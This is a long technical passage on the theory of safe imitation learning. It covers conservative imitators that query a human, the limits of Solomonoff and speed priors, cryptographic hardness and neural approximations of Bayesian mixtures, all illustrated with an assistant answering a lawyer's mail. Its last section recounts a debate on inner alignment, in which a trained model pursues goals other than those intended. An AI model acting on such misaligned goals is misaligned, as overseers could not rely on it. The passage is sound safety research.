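| Log loss, fitted to several parts of the data | H × ln W | Fast for linear models |
| Blocks of K steps, two actions | H/K | Rises steeply with K |
| ρ-estimator on complete episodes | Constant | Impractical for large classes |

All these limits concern the worst case. The limit for fast algorithms also assumes that the learner sees only the expert's recorded actions, not their probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether a learner could do better by querying the expert during training, provided it doesn't settle its rules one step at a time. Their results, like the earlier ones for separate episodes, don't apply to a practice that the lawyer goes through only once. In that case, the limit on the mixture's error rate still holds while the lawyer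 writes the replies.

### The conservative imitator without a true model

None of the five theorems about the conservative imitator applies if the class lacks the true model. The limit on queries contains 1/w(true), which is infinite when w(true) is zero. The true model can't stay in the top set if it isn't in the class, and the proof that it stays there doesn't extend to the nearest model.

The earlier invitation models show why. Model A assigns an acceptance probability 0.8 and model B assigns it 0.4, with prior weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If the lawyer accepts 60% of invitations, B is closer to the lawyer in KL divergence, at 0.081 nats per invitation compared with 0.105 for A. The inverse of B's weight starts at 1.33. An acceptance raises it to 1.67 and a refusal lowers it to 1.11, so its average after one answer is 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 1.11 = 1.44. The argument about a gambler who plays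 only fair games requires this average to equal the starting value. Because the average is higher, the argument no longer gives a bound on the risk that B drops out of the top set.

The imitator can still behave well for a while. With both models in the top set, it accepts with probability 0.4, declines with probability 0.2 and queries the lawyer with probability 0.4. Including the lawyer's answers, 64% of invitations end in an acceptance, close to the lawyer's own 60%. The limit of 1 + θ on each action holds at any step where the lowest probability any model in the top set gives that action is no higher than the true one. Two wrong models can therefore give the same protection as the true model when their probabilities lie on either side of the true one.

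But this protection doesn't last. If α is 0.01, one of the two models typically drops out after a few dozen answers. The imitator then accepts either 40% or 80% of invitations and never asks again. It doesn't detect any error that all the remaining models share. A commenter on the post raises this concern about groups of neural networks, which may share flaws without any of them representing the human. Cohen agrees that their errors may be correlated and claims a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

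The imitator's strongest guarantee depends on models that give a probability of exactly zero to events that the human never causes. But a model that is only approximately right may also give zero probability to something that the lawyer then does, and a single such action eliminates the model. A designer can prevent this by making every model give every action a probability of at least one in a million, but then no model can rule out the assistant sending the confidential file.

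Cohen and colleagues offer no theorem for this case, but they consider it plausible that if the best approximation in the class gives certain bad events a low probability, the imitator will too. This conjecture fails if "best" means closest in behaviour. Suppose that F would never send the confidential file and G sometimes would. F behaves more like the lawyer overall, but after 1,000 threads the odds against it are about 10^78 to 1. Unless α is below about 10^-78, F has left the top set and can't block the action. The conjecture may hold if "best" means the lowest log loss, but the best model could then be G.

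### Models that leave some things open

Paul Christiano expects that a useful bound cannot assume realizability. One proposal for avoiding that assumption, which Vanessa Kosoy favours, is infra-Bayesianism. It replaces each precise model with a set of probability distributions and evaluates each decision under the distribution in the set that is worst for that decision. A model can then leave unspecified the parts of the world that the learner lacks the computing power to predict.

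For example, an imprecise model might specify only that the lawyer accepts between 40% and 80% of invitations. If the true figure is 60%, this model is correct, although A and B are both wrong. It would also be correct if the figure moved between 50% and 70% for reasons the assistant can't see. A class of imprecise models can therefore contain a true one even if no precise model in it matches the lawyer.

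The drawback is that a correct model may constrain the probabilities too loosely. If the conservative imitator used the lowest probabilities that this model allows, it would accept with probability 0.4, decline with probability 0.2 and ask the lawyer about the other 40% of invitations. It would avoid the false agreement that follows when A or B drops out, but the share of queries would never fall unless a narrower model also proved reliable. In the discussion, Kosoy's proposal is a research direction without a theorem for this imitator, and Christiano is fairly uncertain that it will work.

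## The computing time that exact versions need

A larger model class is more likely to contain the lawyer's policy, but an exact mixture needs a forecast from every model in the class. If the class contains every computable distribution, no program can calculate the mixture. Limiting the models' length and running time makes the calculation possible, but each extra bit of allowed length roughly doubles the work.

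### Why no program computes Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff's mixture uses M(x), the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when coin flips supply its program. Each program of l bits that prints x contributes 2^−l to M(x). A computer can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−l whenever one prints x. But it can't tell when the sum is complete, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x later.

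Forecasts are even harder to compute, because they are ratios. The forecast of "accept" after history x is M(x followed by "accept") divided by M(x), and both sums keep rising as the computation runs. If they are 0.008 and 0.010 after a day, the forecast is 0.8. If another program then adds 0.010 to the second sum and nothing to the first, the forecast drops to 0.4.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that these forecasts are limit computable, meaning that some program produces guesses that converge to the right value. Its latest guess can be used at any time and is close if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. According to Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, no program that stops can guarantee a value within a chosen margin of error for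 a quantity of this kind.

M also counts programs that print x and then nothing more, even though the lawyer's correspondence continues. Leike and Hutter prove that if these programs are left out, then for some programming languages no algorithm can produce even a series of guesses that converges to the right values.

M is not computable. Suppose a program could compute its forecasts. A second program could then use the first to build a sequence, always choosing the symbol with the lower forecast. After t steps, this sequence would have a probability of at most 2^−t under M. But the sequence is computable, so by dominance its probability under M can never fall below some fixed positive weight. The two bounds conflict once 2^−t is smaller than that weight, which for a weight of 2^−1000 happens at step 1,001.

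The same construction defeats any computable predictor, as Legg explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* A program runs the predictor on an empty history and outputs the opposite of its prediction. It then runs the predictor on that one symbol, outputs the opposite again, and continues. The predictor is wrong at every step, although the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor randomises its predictions, the program can estimate the probabilities and choose the less likely symbol, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

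A predictor that eventually succeeds on every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long itself. Legg describes one that is only slightly longer. It runs all programs of up to n bits and waits until enough of them have printed the next symbol. But its designer must know how many of these programs go on printing forever, and no general method can compute that number.

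### The price of a time limit

With a time limit, the designer no longer needs that number. Suppose the class contains all programs of at most L bits, and the learner stops each program after t steps per forecast. If one of these programs is the lawyer's policy, its prior weight is at least 2^−L, so the total prediction error is at most L ln 2. Each forecast takes about 2^L × t steps.

The table assumes that t is a million and that the computer performs 10^18 steps per second.

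| L, in bits | Limit on total prediction error | Limit on forecasts off by more than 0.1 | Computing time per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.8 | 2,080 | 0.001 seconds |
| 100 | 69.3 | 6,930 | 40 billion years |
| 1 billion | 690 million | 69 billion | A number of years with about 301 million digits |

Each extra bit of program length adds 0.69 to the limit on the error but doubles the computing time. At one second per forecast, this computer could handle programs of about 40 bits, which is enough to store five characters of text. A computer a million times faster could handle programs only 20 bits longer. The learner can drop programs that the data have almost ruled out, but only after running each of them at least once.

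Earlier data doesn't reduce the computing time enough. Even if it left only 5,300 bits to learn, the point at which the limit on bad forecasts starts to matter within a decade, trying every program of that length would take about 10^1,595 runs.

### Speed priors

A fixed time limit excludes any policy that needs slightly longer. A speed prior instead gives slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002, and *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyses a variant. In this variant, a program of l bits that takes t steps to print the history has a weight of 2^−l/t. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. For example, a 100-bit program that takes 2^20 steps has the same weight as a 110-bit program that takes 2^10.

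The variant can predict any sequence drawn from a distribution that some program can estimate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Let E be the expected loss, over n steps, of a predictor that knows the true distribution. Filan and colleagues prove that the extra loss from using the speed prior is at most

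2D + 2√(ED)

Here D is the total KL divergence, which can grow with n because longer histories take longer to print, but at most in proportion to log n. Suppose a demonstrator who never acts at random follows a program of 1,000 bits that needs n² steps to print n choices. The limit on D is then 1,000 ln 2 + 2 ln n, or 721 after a million choices and 735 after a billion. Because the limit keeps rising, it no longer caps the error over an unlimited lifetime.

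Computing time is a far bigger problem than error. The method of Filan and colleagues works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length l ≤ i bits for 2^(i−l) steps. The first 100 phases take about 2.5 × 10^32 steps in total. To estimate the prior probability S of a history to within a fraction ε, the method needs about 2/(εS) phases. For a history of 30 yes-or-no choices, S can be roughly 2^−30. With ε = 0.1, the method then needs about 21 billion phases, and the total number of steps has more than six billion digits. In general, the running time is doubly exponential in the length of the history, meaning that its exponent also grows exponentially.

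A better method of computing the speed prior may exist, but none can run in polynomial time. If one did, a fast program could use it to write whichever symbol was less likely under the speed prior at each step. Because the program is fast, the speed prior would have to learn its sequence with few errors, but its predictions would be wrong at every step, which is a contradiction.

Schmidhuber's original prior gives a program of length l and running time t a weight of about 2^(−2l)/t. Because it penalises long programs more heavily, computing it takes only exponential time, or polynomial time along a sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time. On such sequences, the number of errors made by a predictor that uses this prior grows only logarithmically with the sequence length n.

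Filan and colleagues leave open whether the faster prior also works for random sequences, but they suspect that no good bound holds. Because of the heavier penalty, their proof guarantees only that the prior assigns a sequence at least roughly the square of its true probability, so the bound on the KL divergence includes the randomness of the choices. If the lawyer accepts 80% of invitations, that adds 0.5 nats per invitation, or 500 nats per thousand, and the bound rules out nothing. The slower prior does have a guarantee for a lawyer whose choices vary, but it takes too long to compute.

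They also describe an older polynomial-time method by Vovk, which requires the designer to fix a time limit in advance. It covers distributions whose program length in bits is proportional to log n, where n is the number of symbols seen. After a million symbols, that length is a fixed multiple of about 20 bits. This is consistent with the time that enumeration takes, since the number of L-bit programs, 2^L, grows only as a power of n if L is proportional to log n.

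### Short keys that no fast learner can find

A clever algorithm can sometimes find the right program much faster than trying every one, but not always if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but secure private-key encryption and digital signatures depend on them. Liu and Pass, in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that they exist if and only if fast algorithms fail, on a noticeable share of strings, to compute the length of the shortest fast program that prints the string.

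Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from a one-way function. It uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit, and no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can distinguish these bits from coin tosses. Suppose a lawyer accepts an invitation whenever such a function, with a 256-bit key, gives a 1 for that invitation's number. If the whole policy takes 2,000 bits to describe, a mixture with unlimited computing time makes at most 2,000 wrong guesses, however many invitations arrive. A polynomial-time learner is wrong about half the time, or about 500,000 times in the first million invitations. The mixture succeeds because it can test all 2^256 (about 10^77) keys.

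This lawyer is hard to predict whatever order the invitations come in. In other cases, the difficulty depends on the order. Blum (1994), in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, constructs a class that a fast learner can learn from random examples, but that no fast learner can learn with few total mistakes if one-way functions exist.

The construction is a binary tree with a secret key of k bits at the top. A pseudorandom generator turns the string at each node into two new strings, one for the left branch and one for the right. This gives 2^k leaves, numbered from left to right, and the last bit of each leaf is the label to predict. Each example consists of a leaf's number and, for every point where the path to that leaf turns left, the string at the node on the right branch. Anyone can use these strings to quickly compute any leaf further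 to the right, but the labels of the leaf itself and of all leaves to its left look random to a fast learner.

If the examples come in random order, the learner keeps the leftmost one seen so far. After m examples, the next one lies further left with probability about 1/(m + 1), which is 1% after 99 examples. Over 100,000 examples, this happens about 12 times, and a learner that guesses each time makes about six mistakes.

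If each new example lies to the left of all the earlier ones, a fast learner makes about 50,000 mistakes. With a key of 256 bits, a learner that takes a majority vote over all the keys still makes at most 256 mistakes.

Blum's class remains hard to learn even when the learner can choose a polynomial number of examples and ask for their labels. So an imitator that had to be fast and right would need to query the human at almost every step.

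Later work extends the result to learners judged by regret, the number of extra mistakes compared with the best model. For some classes of models, no fast learner can, in the worst case, keep its regret over T steps to the order of T^c for any constant c below 1. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) credits this extension to Mark Bun. DAgger's proof relies on a no-regret algorithm, and for these classes there may be no fast one. *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (2020) shows that the gap between learning from random examples and learning online remains even if learning from random examples must also protect the privacy of each example.

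Requiring the learner to be computable can raise the number of mistakes even without a time limit. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the smallest number of mistakes that an unrestricted learner can guarantee. Hasrati and Ben-David (2023), in *On Computable Online Learning*, prove that for some classes, no computable learner can match it.

### Whether people are this hard to predict

Some of what a lawyer sends is cryptographic, such as a digital signature. An imitator can't learn to produce the lawyer's signature from old letters, although a designer can leave signing to other software. People don't compute pseudorandom functions in their heads to make professional judgments, such as whether to accept a meeting, and colleagues often predict each other well. But neither fact proves that a fast learner can find every pattern in a person's choices.

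The hard order in Blum's example also seems contrived, since clients would have to send their messages in the reverse order of a secret list. Assuming that one-way functions exist and that a further conjecture holds, *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) proves that some classes are easier to learn against opponents with limited computing power than against opponents with unlimited power. This doesn't help with Blum's class, because anyone who has the key can quickly produce the examples from right to left.

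An imitator might also succeed without making good predictions. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) modifies Blum's class so that still no fast learner can predict labels one by one with few mistakes, but one can generate new positive examples after seeing random ones. An assistant has a harder task, because it must answer whatever messages arrive and can't choose convenient ones. The paper also constructs a class, based on digital signatures, for which no fast learner can generate new examples, even though finding a rule that fits the data is easy.

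The closest match to imitating a person is a problem that Naor and Rothblum posed in 2006. Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages. Eve watches and must then impersonate Bob well enough that Alice can't tell the difference. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, prove that a fast, general method for Eve exists exactly if one-way functions don't. The number of messages Eve needs to watch is of the order of

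length of the secret / (accuracy² × permitted chance of failure)

For a 256-bit secret, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, that is 256,000 messages, ignoring constants.

If a fast process generated the secret, one-way functions are therefore the only general obstacle. Eve's computing time can grow exponentially with a particular secret's computational depth, which is roughly how many bits shorter the secret's description could be if running time were unlimited. Fast processes rarely produce strings with much depth, but a lawyer's habits come from evolution and decades of experience, so they might have considerable depth.

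Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, prove that a polynomial-time learner can predict most bits of a sequence to any fixed accuracy if and only if a fast method can compress the sequence, block by block, almost to the limit set by its randomness. They also construct a single algorithm that succeeds on every source that some fast learner can predict in this sense, though it may be too slow to use. Because of the first result, how well people's writing compresses is evidence about how predictable they are. Trained neural networks compress text well, which suggests that much of it is not hard to predict in the cryptographic sense. But no fast test can always distinguish real randomness from a pattern that is too hard to find in what remains after compression.

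For an imitator, that difference may not matter. If the eccentric lawyer's assistant replaced the pseudorandom function with a fair coin, its total prediction error would keep growing, but no client with limited computing power and without the key could tell the coin from the function. The substitution fails when someone can check the choice, as a client can check a digital signature.

### The conservative imitator with a time limit

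The conservative imitator has the same problem with computing time, because it must find every model in its top set. Cohen and colleagues suggest a restriction to linear-time programs, which makes this possible. Such a program takes a number of steps at most proportional to the length of the history. No general method can check whether a program always runs in linear time, so in practice the designer has to choose the constant. For example, the imitator could stop any program that takes more than 1,000 steps per recorded character. With a history of ten million characters, each program could then take up to 10 billion steps for one forecast.

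A finite search is enough, even though the class is infinite. Before rescaling, a model's weight never exceeds its prior weight of 2^−length, because each answer multiplies it by a probability. If B is the highest unrescaled weight found so far, any model in the top set must have an unrescaled weight of at least αB, so the search can ignore programs longer than log₂(1/(αB)) bits.

Suppose the true program has 100 bits and α is 2^−110, about a thousandth of the program's prior weight. The lawyer has answered 100 queries about invitations and accepts 80% of them, so the answers typically have a probability of about 2^−72 under the true program. If no other program has a higher weight, the search must cover programs of up to 110 + 100 + 72 = 282 bits, or about 10^85 programs. Each further answer adds about 0.72 bits to this length, which increases the computation by about 65%. When a person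 acts at random, querying improves the imitator's knowledge but makes its next decision require more computation.

The time limit also excludes some humans from the class. A lawyer who consults a slow AI system before replying may follow a policy that no linear-time program can reproduce. This could happen even if the AI system were another conservative imitator, because its search over programs takes far longer than running any one of them.

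The simulation of the travel agent needs less computing time because the twelve probabilities in each model are independent. Each probability has three possible values, so the imitator can calculate the weight of any of the half a million models from 36 numbers.

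## What an approximate learner keeps and loses

No computer can run the exact mixture over a large model class, but a neural network can learn to make nearly the same forecasts. Averaged over the people it learned from, the network's total error has almost the same bound as the mixture's. But for one person, the total error can be very large even when the average gap between the network and the mixture is tiny.

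### Training a network to forecast like a mixture

In each round of training, a program picks a source at random, such as one of many lawyers, draws a sequence of that source's choices, and adjusts the network to lower its log loss on the sequence. The network's input doesn't include the source's identity. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to a new source only through the earlier choices in the current sequence.

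*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) explains why the mixture is the best result this training can produce. Suppose a quarter of the sequences come from model A, which accepts 80% of invitations, and the rest from model B, which accepts 40%. Across all sequences, half of the first replies are acceptances. Among sequences that begin with an acceptance, 56% continue with another. These are the same forecasts the mixture reached by updating its weights. Any other forecasts raise the average log loss by the KL divergence from the mixture to the network. Li and Teng call this gap η (eta). They sum it over a whole sequence and measure it in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

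Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used random programs as sources. When coin flips supply the programs, the outputs follow Solomonoff's mixture, except that the researchers stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They also proved that one can replace the coin flips with almost any computable distribution that gives every program some chance. The one they used produced 137 times as many interesting programs as coin flips did.

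Drawing samples takes much less computation than running every program, but it misses rare sources. These networks trained on at most 64 million sequences, so a source with a weight of 2^−30 had only about a 6% chance of appearing even once.

### How close trained networks come

For simple sources, researchers can calculate the exact mixture and compare a network's forecasts with it. In one test that Genewein and colleagues review, the source was a coin whose bias changed without notice. Over 256 tosses, the networks' total log loss was within about 0.01 nats of the exact method's. Grau-Moya and colleagues used sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. Their largest transformer, the type of network behind current language models, matched the exact calculation, and its forecasts were nearly identical to the exact ones even on a single sequence.

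The networks did not match the exact method on longer sequences. The researchers trained them on sequences of 256 symbols and tested them on 1,024. The exact method works at any length, but LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, got somewhat worse, and the transformers failed completely. This matters for a guarantee about lifetime error because a lawyer's correspondence can easily grow longer than the sequences in the training data.

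Nobody can calculate the exact mixture for random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on its log loss from the lengths of the programs, which the networks never saw. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but the limit is loose, so this doesn't show how close they came to the mixture. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on other tasks, such as reversing a string.

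Large language models provide only indirect evidence. A good forecaster can compress data well, because it needs few bits for symbols it expects. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, had trained only on text but compressed small images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG. A transformer with 200,000 parameters, also trained on text, nearly doubled their size. (These figures leave out the size of the models. Chinchilla is about 140 times as large as the data it compressed, while the small transformer is far smaller than the data.)

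*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression is a weak test of whether a model approximates Solomonoff induction, because any capable predictor exploits visible regularities, whether or not it weights explanations by program length. This objection is right about Solomonoff's prior but doesn't affect the argument about mixtures in general. A network trained on human text approximates a mixture whose weights are shares of the training data, and Li and Teng's results cover any such weights.

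A more direct test relies on the fact that a Bayesian learner can never expect its forecast to drift in a known direction. In the invitation example, the first forecast of "accept" is 0.5. It rises to 0.56 after an acceptance and falls to 0.44 after a refusal, which average to 0.5. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Falck and colleagues, who found that leading language models systematically violated this requirement. They attribute the violations to real networks falling short of the ideal because of too little capacity, too little data and imperfect optimisation.

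### What a small gap allows for one person

Li and Teng ask how large the total prediction error can be for a source with weight w if the network's gap is at most η. Their argument combines two limits. The squared differences between the true source and the exact mixture add up to at most ln 2 × log₂(1/w), which is the familiar bound of ln(1/w). The squared differences between the mixture and the network add up to at most ln 2 × η, on average over everything the mixture might produce. But the lawyer's histories may make up only a share w of what the mixture produces, so on those histories the second sum can be 1/w times as large. Together, these give

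total prediction error ≤ ln 2 × (√log₂(1/w) + √(η/w))²

Leaving out constants, this limit is log(1/w) + η/w. The first term accounts for the error from not knowing the source, and the second for the error from approximation.

Suppose w is 2^−30, so about one training sequence in a billion comes from this lawyer's policy, and η, the gap for the whole sequence, is 0.001 bits. The first term is then 30 and the second is about 1,074,000. With the constants included, the limit is 20.8 for the exact mixture and about 752,000 for the network. The gap would have to be below 3 × 10^−8 bits to bring the second term down to 30.

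The large term is not an artefact of the proof. Li and Teng construct a predictor whose error is nearly this large, using a rare prefix, which is an opening that almost no training sequence shares. Adapted to the inbox, the construction works as follows:

1. There are 2^30 equally common lawyers, and none of them acts at random. Each answers the first 30 invitations with a different pattern of acceptances and refusals, then accepts everything.
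2. The exact mixture gives each of the first 30 replies a probability of one half. After that, it forecasts perfectly, so its total error is 15.
3. The flawed predictor copies the mixture everywhere, with one exception. After one particular lawyer's opening, it gives "accept" a probability of one half for the next N invitations.
4. Each of these bad forecasts costs one bit, but only in one training sequence out of 2^30. The predictor's gap is therefore N/2^30 bits, and a gap of 0.001 allows N to be 1,073,741.
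5. When the predictor works for that lawyer, the opening is certain to occur. Each bad forecast adds one half to the total error, which comes to about 536,900.

At 100 invitations a day, the predictor would toss a coin for 29 years about a lawyer who always accepts.

Li and Teng prove that the same thing can happen with the mixture over all computable distributions. For infinitely many sources, some predictor with a gap of at most η has a total error on the order of η × 2^K. Each extra bit in the source's description adds 0.69 to the bound on the exact mixture's total error but doubles the error that approximation can cause.

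Even the small gaps in the experiments are too large to give a useful error limit for rare sources. The gap of 0.01 nats for the changing coin is about 0.014 bits. With two outcomes, the squared error can't exceed 2 per step, or 512 over 256 tosses. For a source rarer than about one in 40,000, a gap of that size gives a limit above 512.

### Averages, groups and one particular lawyer

The network does much better on average over sources. Li and Teng prove that if each source occurs as often as it did in training, the network's average total error exceeds the exact mixture's by at most ln 2 × η, or 0.0007 in the example. The two results are consistent, because an error of 536,900 for one lawyer in 2^30 adds only 0.0005 to the average.

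This helps explain how a model can score well on broad tests and fail badly for someone unusual. If an evaluator tested the flawed predictor on a million randomly chosen lawyers, the chance of including the one it fails would be less than one in a thousand.

Between these extremes, Li and Teng consider a test population that differs from the training population. Let C be the largest factor by which any source is more common in the test than in training. The average extra error, compared with the exact mixture for the test population, is then at most

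ln 2 × (√log₂ C + √(Cη))²

The table applies this formula with η = 0.001.

| Who the network is tested on | C | Limit on the average extra error |
|---|---|---|
| The same mix of people as in training | 1 | 0.0007 |
| Lawyers only, if they supplied one training sequence in 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 |
| One lawyer with a weight of 2^−30 | 1.07 billion | 752,000 |

An imitator of one particular human is in the last row. Evidence that a network predicts lawyers well applies to the second row, and it provides almost no guarantee that the network will predict the particular lawyer whose mail the assistant will answer.

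A designer can reduce C by changing the training data. If a tenth of the sequences in a further round of training come from this lawyer's policy, C falls to 10. If the gap relative to the new mixture is the same as before, the limit on the total error falls from 752,000 to 2.6. Drawing the other nine tenths from the original data protects the forecasts for everyone else.

Those sequences are hard to get. The theorem requires independent sequences from the lawyer's policy, each with its own clients and chance events, but the lawyer has had only one career. Copying the record of that career many times would not show the network what the lawyer would have done in other circumstances. Oversampling people who resemble the lawyer is more realistic, but it lowers the average error for that group and doesn't guarantee a low error for each member.

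The choice of programming language also matters more for an approximate learner. For the exact mixture over all programs, switching languages adds at most a constant to the error limit. For an approximate learner, switching can multiply the increase in that limit caused by approximation by up to 4^c, where c is the largest change, in bits, in the length of any source's shortest program. If c is 20, that factor is about a trillion.

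Li and Teng suggest two changes to training. If the training sequences carry labels, the designer can minimise the excess loss in the worst category instead of the average. This would protect a lawyer who had a separate category, but the designer would have to estimate how much of that lawyer's log loss is unavoidable. Alternatively, the designer can minimise the average of the log loss raised to a power p, which penalises rare large losses more heavily. Approximation then adds (η/w)^(1/p) to the bound, plus a term that grows slowly with the length of the sequence. With p = 2, a million becomes about a thousand, but η now measures the gap in the new loss, so the same value of η doesn't mean the same accuracy.

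Finite training data can also make the expected error infinite. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the network can represent only two models, one that gives heads a probability of zero and one that gives it a probability of one quarter. With probability 2^−m, all m training tosses come up tails. Training then selects the first model, whose log loss is infinite as soon as heads appears. The expected KL divergence is therefore infinite for every m.

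The squared error does not have this problem. Li and Teng prove that the part due to limited data shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the rate depends on the probability of the least likely sequence that can occur. If all sequences of 30 yes-or-no choices are possible, the proof guarantees that this part is small only after more than 10^17 training sequences.

### Errors that shrink too slowly

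A lifetime guarantee also requires errors to shrink fast enough. If the excess log loss at step n is proportional to n^−β, where β measures how quickly the learner improves, its sum over all steps is finite only when β is above 1. The table assumes an excess of 0.1 nats at the first step.

| β | Total excess after 1 million steps | Total excess after 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27,900 | 1,761,000 |
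| 0.5 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With β = 0.5, the learner improves at every step and its average error tends to zero, but its total error grows without bound. This can't happen with an exact mixture whose class contains the true model, because its total error must stay below ln(1/w(true)).

An ideal Bayesian learner can also have a total error that grows slowly, so slow growth doesn't prove that an approximation is bad. Suppose an ideal learner estimates the bias of a coin, and every value between 0 and 1 is possible. No single value has a positive prior weight, so the bound doesn't apply, and the total grows with the logarithm of n. The row for β = 1 resembles this growth.

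The relevant curve follows one person's choices in order. Developers more often plot a network's average loss against the amount of training data, which mixes many people and resets at every new sequence. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments in which networks discovered the structure of a dataset at about the rate Bayesian theory predicts. But a curve measured over a limited range can't show that the total excess loss stays finite. If the network has fixed parameters and can read only a fixed amount of text at once, its excess loss may level off above zero, and the total then grows in proportion to the number of steps.

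### Deciding when to ask

A conservative imitator uses a separate forecast from each credible model, but a network trained on log loss gives only their average, so approximating the mixture doesn't approximate the imitator. Suppose two models are equally credible. If both give "accept" a probability of 0.5, the imitator never queries, but if one gives it 0 and the other gives it 1, the imitator always queries. The network forecasts 0.5 in both cases.

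The two cases would differ in the network's forecast after one more answer about the same kind of invitation. The forecast would still be 0.5 in the first case and would be 0 or 1 in the second. A designer could therefore tell from a perfectly Bayesian network's forecasts how much its models disagree. But the violations that Falck and colleagues found concern this kind of update, so a designer can't simply rely on this method.

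The conservative imitator was still intractable in 2024, according to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Practical systems use a simpler method, training several networks on the same record of the expert's actions and querying the expert when the networks disagree. EnsembleDAgger compares the networks' outputs with fixed thresholds. ThriftyDAgger adjusts its threshold to reach a target query rate and estimates how safe the situation is.

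Firouzkouhi and colleagues compared both ensemble methods with their own method, CRSAIL, which uses distance from labelled situations instead of disagreement. Each ensemble had five networks. The table shows each method's total queries as a share of DAgger's total.

| Simulated task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
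| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Hopping on one leg | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

A low query count can also mean that the learner failed to ask when it should have. On the pushing task, ThriftyDAgger reached 95% of the expert's reward in all five runs that started from the smallest set of demonstrations, but in only one of the five that started from the largest. The experiments measured reward, not how closely the learner's behaviour matched the expert's.

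Firouzkouhi and colleagues argue that disagreement about actions reflects both ignorance, which more data can remove, and real randomness in the expert's choices. If a lawyer accepts 70% of invitations of some kind, networks that each output a single action may keep disagreeing however much data they have. The conservative imitator avoids this because it compares probabilities, and there is no disagreement when every model assigns acceptance a probability of 0.7. CRSAIL avoids it too, but its distance measure can miss small differences that matter, such as whether a message comes from a client or the client's opponent.

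A more serious problem arises when all the networks make the same mistake. Suppose every urgent message in the lawyer's record came from an existing client, and the lawyer accepted every request in those messages. "Accept urgent requests" and "accept requests from existing clients" both fit the record perfectly. If the first rule is easier for a network to learn, all five networks may learn it. When the opposing side sends an urgent request, the networks give "accept" probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99. Even if the assistant uses the lowest of these, it accepts with probability 0.97, although the lawyer would refuse. A single credible model with the second rule would have blocked the acceptance and triggered a query.

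Adding networks helps only if some of them are likely to find the right rule. If each has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the probability that all of them miss it is 59% with five networks and 0.5% with fifty. If the chance is one in a million, the probability that all fifty miss it is 99.995%. In an exact top set, a model's place depends on its weight, not on how easily training would find it.

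### Can training be treated as Bayesian updating?

The 2021 discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* includes a long dispute about whether results for Bayesian learners say anything about trained networks. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment" for the problem of getting a trained model to pursue what its training was meant to teach, first objected that the paper assumed the problem away. After another participant explained that Bayesian updating stood for the training process and not for the finished model, he withdrew that objection and called the analysis relevant. But he still thought that most of the danger lay in the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. (Gradient descent is the usual training method, which changes a network's parameters in small steps that lower its loss.)

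Vanessa Kosoy replied that there is no sharp line between the two. In her view, any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian reasoning, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data relative to some rich prior. Hubinger accepted that gradient descent must do something approximately Bayesian, but doubted that this would provide error bounds. He compared it to finding the single most credible model, whereas the conservative imitator needs several of the most credible models. Kosoy suggested collecting several models by starting from different random parameters or adding noise to the training. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and seem to vary less as they get larger. The five networks that learn the same wrong rule illustrate his concern.

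Paul Christiano added that efficient algorithms probably run one model most of the time, so keeping every credible model would multiply the computation needed for each decision. If harmful models together have a thousand times the weight of the true one, he would expect roughly a thousandfold increase.

Michael Cohen argued that a good learner would consider any model a human could think of, even if it searched by rules of thumb. Hubinger disagreed, because a local search finds only the well-performing model that is easiest to reach. A follow-up post from May 2021, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, argues that if designers specified the objective, the data and the prior correctly, the best possible result of training would be safe, and the only inner alignment problem left would be the manipulation of an imperfect search.

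Kosoy also proposed training a single network to know when to ask. It would practise in artificial environments and receive a reward of zero for a query. For a forecast, its reward would be

1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (p + ε)/(q + ε)

Here p is the forecast probability of an outcome, q is its true probability, and δ and ε are small numbers that the designer chooses. A perfect forecast receives a reward of δ, slightly more than the reward for a query. If δ is 0.1, ε is one in a million and the network assigns a probability of 0.001 to something that never happens, its reward is about −900. The formula therefore penalizes forecasting a rare event as many times more likely than it is, an error the conservative imitator is designed to avoid.

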